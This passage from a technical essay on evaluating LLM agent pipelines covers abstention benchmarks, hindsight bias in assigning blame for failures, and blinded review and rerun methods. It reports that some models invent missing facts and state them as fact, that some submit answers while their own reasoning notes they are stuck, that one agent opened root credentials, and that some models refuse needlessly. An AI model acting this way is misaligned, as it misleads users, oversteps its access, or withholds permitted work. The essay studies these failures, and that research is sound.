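| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 95% | 60% | 95% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 83% | 64% | 74% | 75% |

The models rarely failed when they had complete information, but they often reached a conclusion when they had too little. A physician examined 245 errors made with a step-by-step prompt and found that in 186, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item, much as the museum's answer writer does when it invents a year.

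Watanabe and colleagues argue that reducing premature conclusions inevitably increases needless abstention, meaning refusals to answer when the information is sufficient. This trade-off is common but apparently avoidable. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick showed it, but Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on cases with insufficient information without getting worse on cases with sufficient information. Across all models and prompts, the correlation between accuracy on the two kinds of cases was −0.35 and not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the study with half as many cases, it was −0.45 and significant.

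*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of questions, testing 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from. A prompt describing when not to answer helped without causing many needless abstentions.

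Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. But the reasoning models often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer anyway, which is useful to know when reading traces. If a component's recorded reasoning mentions the gap but its output does not, the evaluator can fault the component for not reporting it, without risk of hindsight bias.

Partial evidence makes a gap harder to recognize. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked small open models which disease a drug treats, with five diseases and "not enough information" as options. Each question came with a page that named the disease, only its broader family, or neither. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8 percent of the time when the page named neither, but 55.3 percent when it named only the family. Two other models of similar size showed the same pattern.

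To rule out differences between the questions, Rayeed and colleagues edited pages that named the disease. The models abstained 17.4 points less often when the researchers replaced the disease's name with the name of its family than when they deleted the sentence. Instructing the models to decline when a page named only a broad category did not solve the problem. Similarly, a museum page that dates the opening to "the 1970s" might lead an answer writer to guess a year when it would not have guessed from a page with no date.

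### How often agents ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid 1,131 gaps in 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick." Agents could ask a simulated person questions, but the person revealed a missing fact only if a question targeted it. Solving a task required resolving all its gaps, usually three to five.

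The researchers measured recall, the share of gaps that an agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that targeted a gap. They combined these into a score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80 percent recall but 8 percent precision, so it scores 14.5 percent. The table shows results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

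| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4 percent when it had to ask for missing information. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but did not always act on it. In 45 percent of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Training can improve this behavior. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including kinds it had not trained on.

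AppWorld-UL tests agents on 516 tasks in simulated shopping, music and other everyday apps. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6 percent of them. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8 percent, but this rose to 78.1 percent when Chen and colleagues gave it the information it would otherwise have had to get from the user. Much of its difficulty therefore came from interacting with the user rather than operating the apps.

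*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these tests and comes from a different team than TextResNet. It combined five models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context, and tested them on 48 tasks, with 20,160 runs in total. Agents asked for clarification in 31.8 percent of runs when the request omitted the goal, but in only 4.9 percent when it omitted a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of the runs with unclear or missing information, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent for the other three harnesses.

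### The cost of needless abstention

Answering without complete information is not always a fault, because declining to answer can also do harm. In medicine, needless abstention can delay treatment or lead to unnecessary tests. In programming, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), excess questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers.

A simple calculation shows when a component should answer despite some doubt. Let a right answer be worth 1, a report that information is missing be worth 0, and a wrong answer cost k. A component whose answer has probability p of being right should give it if

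p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 90 percent. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from pages that named only the disease family, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. Answering was worthwhile on average only if a wrong answer did less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one did good, and a ratio that low is hard to defend for medical questions.

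An evaluator needs some idea of k to tell whether a cautious answer was needless, so the developer should state in the instructions how sure the component has to be before it answers. Many scorers effectively set k to 0 by scoring both a wrong answer and an honest "not stated" as zero, so a prompt optimizer that relies on task scores can favor guessing.

A component may also be right to abstain on only part of a question. If it is asked who founded a museum and when it opened, and the page it was given names only the founder, it should name the founder and say that it doesn't have the opening year. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests this kind of partial abstention.

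An evaluator that demands too much caution could teach a component to abstain needlessly. If the evaluator repeatedly faults the answer writer for not reporting gaps, an optimizer may add a rule to the writer's prompt to report missing information whenever in doubt. The writer might then report that a date is missing when the page gives it indirectly. A developer can check for this by testing the new prompt on pages with and without the date.

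### Whether the gap was visible

The main argument for a strict rule against blame is that it protects working components from needless rewrites, but the rule can also hide a fault that a developer could fix. If no page in the collection gives the museum's opening year and the answer writer says "1968" anyway, the developer can only improve how the answer writer handles the gap. An evaluator that excuses the answer because the year was missing hides that problem from the developer.

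The argument for strictly requiring components to notice missing information is that silent guesses are dangerous, because later components and users can't tell them from facts. But an evaluator can say after almost any failure that the component "should have known that it did not know," and this is hindsight bias again if only the outcome shows that something was missing. The evaluator should ask whether the gap was visible in what the component had when it acted, meaning its instructions, its input, and anything its tools had returned.

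Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. Contradictions remained the easiest to find without exploring, probably because both conflicting statements were often in the description. A better model might have found more than 11 percent, but many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. An evaluator with a list of the gaps could easily overestimate how obvious they were at the start.

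The same test gives different verdicts in other cases:

| What the component did | What its input showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The museum's answer writer gave 1968 | The question asked for a year, and the page had no opening date | At fault for not reporting the gap |
| An agent checked one order of five without finding the item | The list showed four more orders | At fault for not searching further |
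| An agent broke a rule that nobody had given it | Nothing suggested that such a rule existed | Not at fault |
| An answer writer repeated a false date from its page | Nothing in the input conflicted with the date | Not at fault |

In AM-Bench, when the request omitted a restriction, agents completed 77.5 percent of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but their success rate was zero because the scorer still enforced the restriction. With full instructions, agents had obeyed the restrictions in 98.7 percent of runs, so most of the violations probably came from not knowing the rules. Still, agents may have been able to notice some of the gaps. In one task, an agent that hadn't been told about the restriction read a file of root credentials, which give full control of an account. A competent agent might have asked before opening such a file, even without a rule against it.

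False information raises a similar problem. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on sets of five passages. In one condition, the researchers replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, left no answer in the other four, and expected the models to abstain. According to summaries of the study in CLADE and *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, telling models to abstain works when the answer is missing but not when a passage is misleading. Abstaining here would be useful, but a model that doesn't know the true answer may have no way to detect the change. An evaluator who faults it for trusting the passage is relying on the reference answer.

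To apply the test, an evaluator should name the sign that the component missed. For the invented opening year of 1968, the evaluator can point out that the question asks for a year and the page gives no opening date, which is true whether the museum opened in 1974 or 1934. If the only sign the evaluator can name is that the answer turned out to be wrong, it should withdraw the criticism.

A no-hindsight instruction could tell the evaluator not to fault a component for lacking a fact, except when it made an unsupported claim, or when the gap was visible and it failed to fetch the fact, ask for it or report it missing even though its instructions and tools allowed it to. TextResNet's one-line warning has no such exception, so the evaluator must decide whether to excuse an answer writer that invents a year in the same way as one that admits the year is missing.

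## Hiding the outcome and rerunning the component

A developer can hide the reference answer until the evaluator has given a verdict, or rerun the component to find out what it could have done with its input. Unlike a no-hindsight instruction, neither procedure relies on the evaluator to ignore information it already has.

### A blinded review

Blinding is easier with language models than with people, because a new model call starts with only its prompt and its training. Christian and Mazor's models were also much better at following a blinded copy's judgment than at imagining what that judgment would be.

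A blinded review judges one component at a time:

1. The evaluator receives the component's instructions, its input and a list of its tools, and writes what a competent component could produce from them.
2. It receives the component's actual output and gives a verdict, which a program saves.
3. It receives the reference answer and looks for faults it missed. It may add a criticism only if it can quote the part of the input that the component misused.

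In the museum example, the evaluator would write that the page has no opening date and that the answer writer should say so. The writer did, so the evaluator would find no mistake. When the evaluator then learned that the year was 1974, it would have no passage to quote as evidence that the writer made a mistake.

The last step matters when a wrong answer looks right. Suppose the page says that the founder "retired in 1973 and opened the museum the following spring," and the writer answers that the museum opened in 1973. A blinded evaluator might skim the sentence and accept the answer. Seeing the correct answer, 1974, would prompt it to reread the sentence, which supports criticizing the writer. The developer can also compare the two verdicts to measure how much seeing the answer changes this evaluator's judgments.

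The score and the later steps of the run can also reveal the outcome, so the developer has to hide them. The choice of traces is also a clue, because an evaluator that receives only failed runs has reason to look for a fault in each one. The developer can mix in successful runs without marking them, which also shows how often the evaluator criticizes work that was good enough to succeed.

Log files sometimes contain less obvious clues. *Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, is a collection of failures that researchers made by inserting an error into a successful run. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), which presents a method for finding the faulty step, reports that some of the collection's logs reveal the inserted error. In one set of 811 runs, the system kept a second record of its instructions, and in 636 of those runs the inserted error was the only event that differed from that record.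 Other logs had fields marking which turns were inserted. Guo and colleagues deleted the fields containing these clues before testing any evaluator.

Blinding can't remove an answer that the evaluator learned in training.

### Scores with and without the reference answer

Hiding the answer could make an evaluator miss real faults. The best-known test of this used Who&When, a collection of 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. A hand-built team of agents produced 58 of them, and automatically assembled teams produced the other 126. GPT-4o had to name the agent and the step at fault. The table shows how often its answers matched the human labels.

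| How GPT-4o read the log | Reference answer | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | shown | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| All at once | hidden | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | shown | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| One step at a time | hidden | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
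| Random guess | | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, hiding the answer changed its accuracy by about three percentage points or less. When it read the automatic teams' failures one step at a time, hiding the answer led it to find the right step in roughly 13 fewer of the 126 failures, a drop of about 10 percentage points. An evaluator that has not seen how the run ends may depend more on the answer to recognize a mistake.

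Some of that drop may come from fairer judgment. If the human labels contain hindsight bias, a fairer evaluator will match them less often.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they were low partly because the logs had no step numbers, a problem unrelated to blame that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified in *DoVer*. In 13.8 percent of the hand-built team's failures and 20.6 percent of the others, GPT-4o named a step beyond the end of the log. Numbering the steps raised its step accuracy from 6.0 to 20.7 percent on the first group and from 15.3 to 40.5 percent on the second. Those runs included the reference answer, but Ma and colleagues report similar results without it, so numbering the steps made more difference than providing the answer.

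*RAFFLES* (2025) raised the scores further by having one model repeatedly check its reasoning against comments from other models. With Claude Sonnet 4, it reached 27.6 percent on the hand-built team and 51.6 percent on the automatically built ones.

### What "correct" means in a decisive error

The labels in Who&When depend on Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive error. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ[i,t] be the run that results from replacing component i's action at step t with a correct one and letting the later steps adjust. Then

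Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i,t]) = 0, and Δ(i,t) = 0 otherwise

The component to blame is the one with Δ = 1 at the earliest step.

The result depends on what "correct" means. If it means what someone with full knowledge would have done, the step that gives the final answer always qualifies, because replacing its output with the reference answer makes any failed run succeed. Earlier steps often qualify too, and the rule picks the earliest. In the museum pipeline, the run would have succeeded if the retriever had returned a page that gave the year, so the retriever would be at fault under the rule even if the collection has no such page.

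"Correct" could instead mean what a competent component would have produced with the same instructions and input. The two readings give different verdicts:

| Component | Correct with full knowledge | Correct for a competent component |
|---|---|---|
| Answer writer | Decisive, because it could have output 1974 | Not decisive, because it would still report the gap |
| Retriever, if a page with the year exists | Decisive | Decisive if a competent search would have found the page |
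| Retriever, if no page has the year | Decisive | Not decisive |

If no page has the year, the second reading correctly leaves nobody to blame, but Who&When has no way to record that verdict. Under its annotator guidelines, which Ma and colleagues reprint, an annotator who finds that no agent made an obvious mistake must still "decide one single agent in your mind."

The effect appears in the 29 labels that Ma and colleagues reviewed. They considered 14 uncertain, and for 7 of those they found no clear error at the labeled step. Of the 15 they accepted, 5 point to a step where a content filter had stopped the model's reply, which is hard to call an agent's mistake.

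An evaluator has to decide which actions were mistakes before the formula can pick out the ones that changed the result.

### Newer benchmarks

Experts disagree about blame even when they have the answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark for which three specialists independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by only one.

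The specialists knew the reference answer and whether the run had succeeded. The language models under test saw only the task and the log. Another model graded their reasoning on how it compared with the specialists' explanations and on whether it avoided "hindsight knowledge." A model could therefore lose points when a specialist's explanation relied on the answer or the outcome, which the model had not seen.

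Each model read every log three times and ranked the steps by how often it had blamed them. A score of 1 means the ranking matched the specialists' votes exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from a hand-built team and 0.79 on logs from automatically built teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guesses. Combining single readings by models from different developers scored slightly higher than three readings by one model.

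From these results, In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at attribution mainly because older benchmarks accept only one right answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but they also numbered the steps in their prompt, which Ma and colleagues had already found to help a great deal, and tested mostly newer models.

*Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by replaying a successful run exactly up to a certain step and then inserting an error, so the starting point of each of its 12,326 failures is known. But some step is always at fault, much as the correct answer in TextResNet's shuffled-input test was always "upstream." Neither test can show whether an evaluator blames a component when the information was simply missing.

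In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested eight methods on both collections, using the same model each time and without the reference answer. The table compares the step accuracy of their method, BLADE, with that of a single reading of the whole log.

| Failures | Single reading | BLADE |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built team | 24.1% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatic teams | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One system | 78.7% | 80.9% |
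| Who&When Pro, DyLAN system | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT system | 54.3% | 65.4% |

A single blinded reading now finds the right step far more often than GPT-4o did in 2025, when the figures for the first two rows were 3.5 and 13.5 percent. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the tests with the answer shown, so they did not measure how much accuracy a current evaluator loses when blinded. The loss may be small, since supplying the solution changed the accuracy of AgentScope, the system with formal rules for types of failure, by less than two points.

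BLADE compares what an agent received with what the agent did with it, so it needs no reference answer. In one example, a program correctly calculated that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. BLADE labels the misreading as a new error and the repetitions as inherited ones. It then rereads the whole run with these labels and chooses the step to blame. Adding the labels raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points over a version that only traced dependencies between steps.

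The labels are much more informative about inserted errors than about natural ones. When BLADE found a new error in an agent's decision, that decision was the labeled cause 59.5 percent of the time in the Magentic-One runs of *Who&When Pro*, where errors were inserted, but only 11.9 percent of the time in Who&When, where they occurred naturally. Natural runs probably contain more mistakes that made no difference, and their labels are less certain. BLADE doesn't see the answer, but it does see the later steps of the run while it checks each decision.

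### Three reruns of one component

An evaluator can only estimate what a competent component would have done, but a developer can find out by rerunning the component on its original input, rerunning it with the missing fact added, and running a stronger model on the original input.

Suppose a developer does this 20 times for each of two failures of the museum's answer writer. In the first, the page lacks the opening year. In the second, the year is in the last line of a long page. The table shows, with made-up counts, how many runs produced the answer 1974.

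| Page | Same writer, same input | Same writer, year added | Stronger writer, same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year absent | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Year in the last line | 7 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The stronger writer succeeds when the page has the year and fails when it doesn't, so the original writer's failure is a local fault only when the page has the year. Rerunning the original writer several times also shows that it sometimes finds the year, which a single trace can't reveal.

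The developer learns almost nothing by adding the year to the prompt. If the prompt contains "The museum opened in 1974," the writer only has to copy it, and it gets 20 out of 20 whatever was wrong before. The developer can confirm that the writer is copying by adding 1968 instead and checking whether it answers 1968 every time.

Adding the missing fact is more informative when the component must still work out the answer from it. If the user had asked how many years the museum had been open by 2000, a writer given the opening year would have to subtract. A wrong answer would then reveal a fault in the writer that the missing year had hidden. Evaluators can also add a whole page on the museum's history to test whether the writer can find the year in realistic material.

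Results from the stronger writer can also be misleading. It may have learned the year in training, which a run without any page would reveal. It may also be better than any reasonable standard of competence requires, for example if only the most expensive model available can find the year in a very long page.

When the page lacks the year, the developer should also count invented years, because a count of right answers does not distinguish an invented year from a report that the year is missing.

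### Rerunning a system from a suspected step

In a larger system, the developer has to restore the run to an earlier point and let every later agent continue from there. DoVer automates this by dividing a failed log into separate attempts at the task, selecting a likely faulty step in each, and rewriting the plan or an instruction at that step. It then reruns the system from the edited step three times.

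Ma and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4o agents on failures from two sets of web research tasks, AssistantBench and GAIA, and one set of math problems, GSMPlus. They counted a guess as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but made little or no progress. In most inconclusive cases, the agents did not carry out the edit.

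| Failures | Edits | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

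Rerunning a failed task can refute a guess made from reading the log. In one case, a model reading the log blamed a web-browsing agent for not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. DoVer told the agent to open the file, and it did, but the run failed again. A prompt optimizer acting on the original guess would have tried to fix the wrong thing.

The inconclusive cases often came from an agent's limits. In one case, a browsing agent received an instruction from DoVer to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and fixed PDF handling, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases. The fair test holds an agent's tools constant as well as its input, so this agent was not at fault for failing to jump to the bottom.

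A successful rerun can still lead to unfair blame. The model that writes DoVer's edits sees the reference answer, so an edit could add a fact that the agent had no way to know. The run would then succeed for the same reason the museum's writer does when the developer adds 1974. A developer can guard against this by allowing only edits that point to something the component already had. For example, "Read the last line of the page again" can help only if the last line has the year.

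*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the rerun to correct the diagnosis. The method picks a suspect step, replays the run with a repair aimed at that diagnosis, and treats a change from failure to success as evidence when it makes its final choice. It located errors more accurately than other methods using the same evaluator model on all four benchmarks tested, with the largest gains on runs that used tools in a structured way. Lin and colleagues also report that it gives useful error locations when no reference answer is available.

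Executing code and tests can help an evaluator even if it does not replay the agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared evaluators that only read logs of programming tasks with evaluators that could also execute code and tests. The best evaluator, which could execute code, agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.93 between the human annotators. The benefit varied between models. The weaker ones tended to blame the agent's own failures on a defective task and to build plausible defenses of the agent, so reading alone can also lead an evaluator to blame the agent too little.

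Replaying a run takes much more effort than reading it. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures because the published Who&When logs did not contain enough to restore a system from its messages. Making one agent framework able to save and restore runs took about a thousand lines of code and a few days of an engineer's time. On the GAIA failures of mixed difficulty, DoVer needed about 12 reruns per failure.

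### Random variation between runs

A component may fail once and succeed the next time with nothing changed. A success after an edit is therefore evidence for the edit only if unedited reruns succeed less often. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods based on critiquing the finished answer, and neither turned any of 26 failures into a success. But they report no reruns from the same step without an edit.

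This matters for the "confirmed" column. Suppose that unedited reruns would succeed 20 percent of the time. The chance that at least two of three succeed is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

DoVer would then confirm about 10 percent of useless edits, which is not far below the 15.3 percent it confirmed on AssistantBench. The true rate for unedited reruns could be much lower, but measuring it would require a control. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the REFLECT experiments included controls with a placebo message and with a repair at the wrong step.

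Three runs are also too few to rule much out, since a component that succeeds 60 percent of the time will still fail all three about 6 percent of the time. An evaluator needs about 23 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20 and 60 percent, and about 140 of each to have the same chance with rates of 20 and 35 percent.

Some failed runs have no single step that caused the failure. *Before the Fall* compares how often an agent fails when restarted from a point partway through a run with how often it fails from the beginning. If the two rates are the same, nothing the agent did before that point made failure more likely. Of 25 natural failures by small models, 13 had a point at which the chance of failure had clearly risen, 5 were failures from the start, and 7 were too unstable to classify.

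Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a log, even with the outcome hidden, can't show whether an event caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want anyone who blames an earlier event to restore the run, change only that event and let the agent continue. They also want researchers to measure how faithfully the restored run reproduces the original, and they found no earlier method, including DoVer and REFLECT, that reports this measurement.

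Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment shows that a rerun can differ from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. They saved a simulated system at 24 points and restored it, using a fixed script in place of a language model so that the agent added no randomness. The system's tools failed at random, 5 percent of the time in one version and 20 percent in the other. Restored copies that started from the same random seed always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points in the first version and at 20 in the second, because the saved files left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched.

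The final score was the same every time, so a developer who checked only whether the runs passed would not have noticed the differences. For the same reason, the experiment does not show that such differences change verdicts in practice. A simple precaution is to restore the run twice, edit only one copy, and compare it with the unedited copy instead of the original log. With a language model, each copy needs to be run many times because the replies vary anyway.

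Cost will usually limit how many failures a developer can rerun. BLADE's analysis of 1,228 logs cost an estimated $1.90 in total, so a developer can afford a blinded reading of every failure. Reruns make more sense for the few verdicts that would change a component's prompt.
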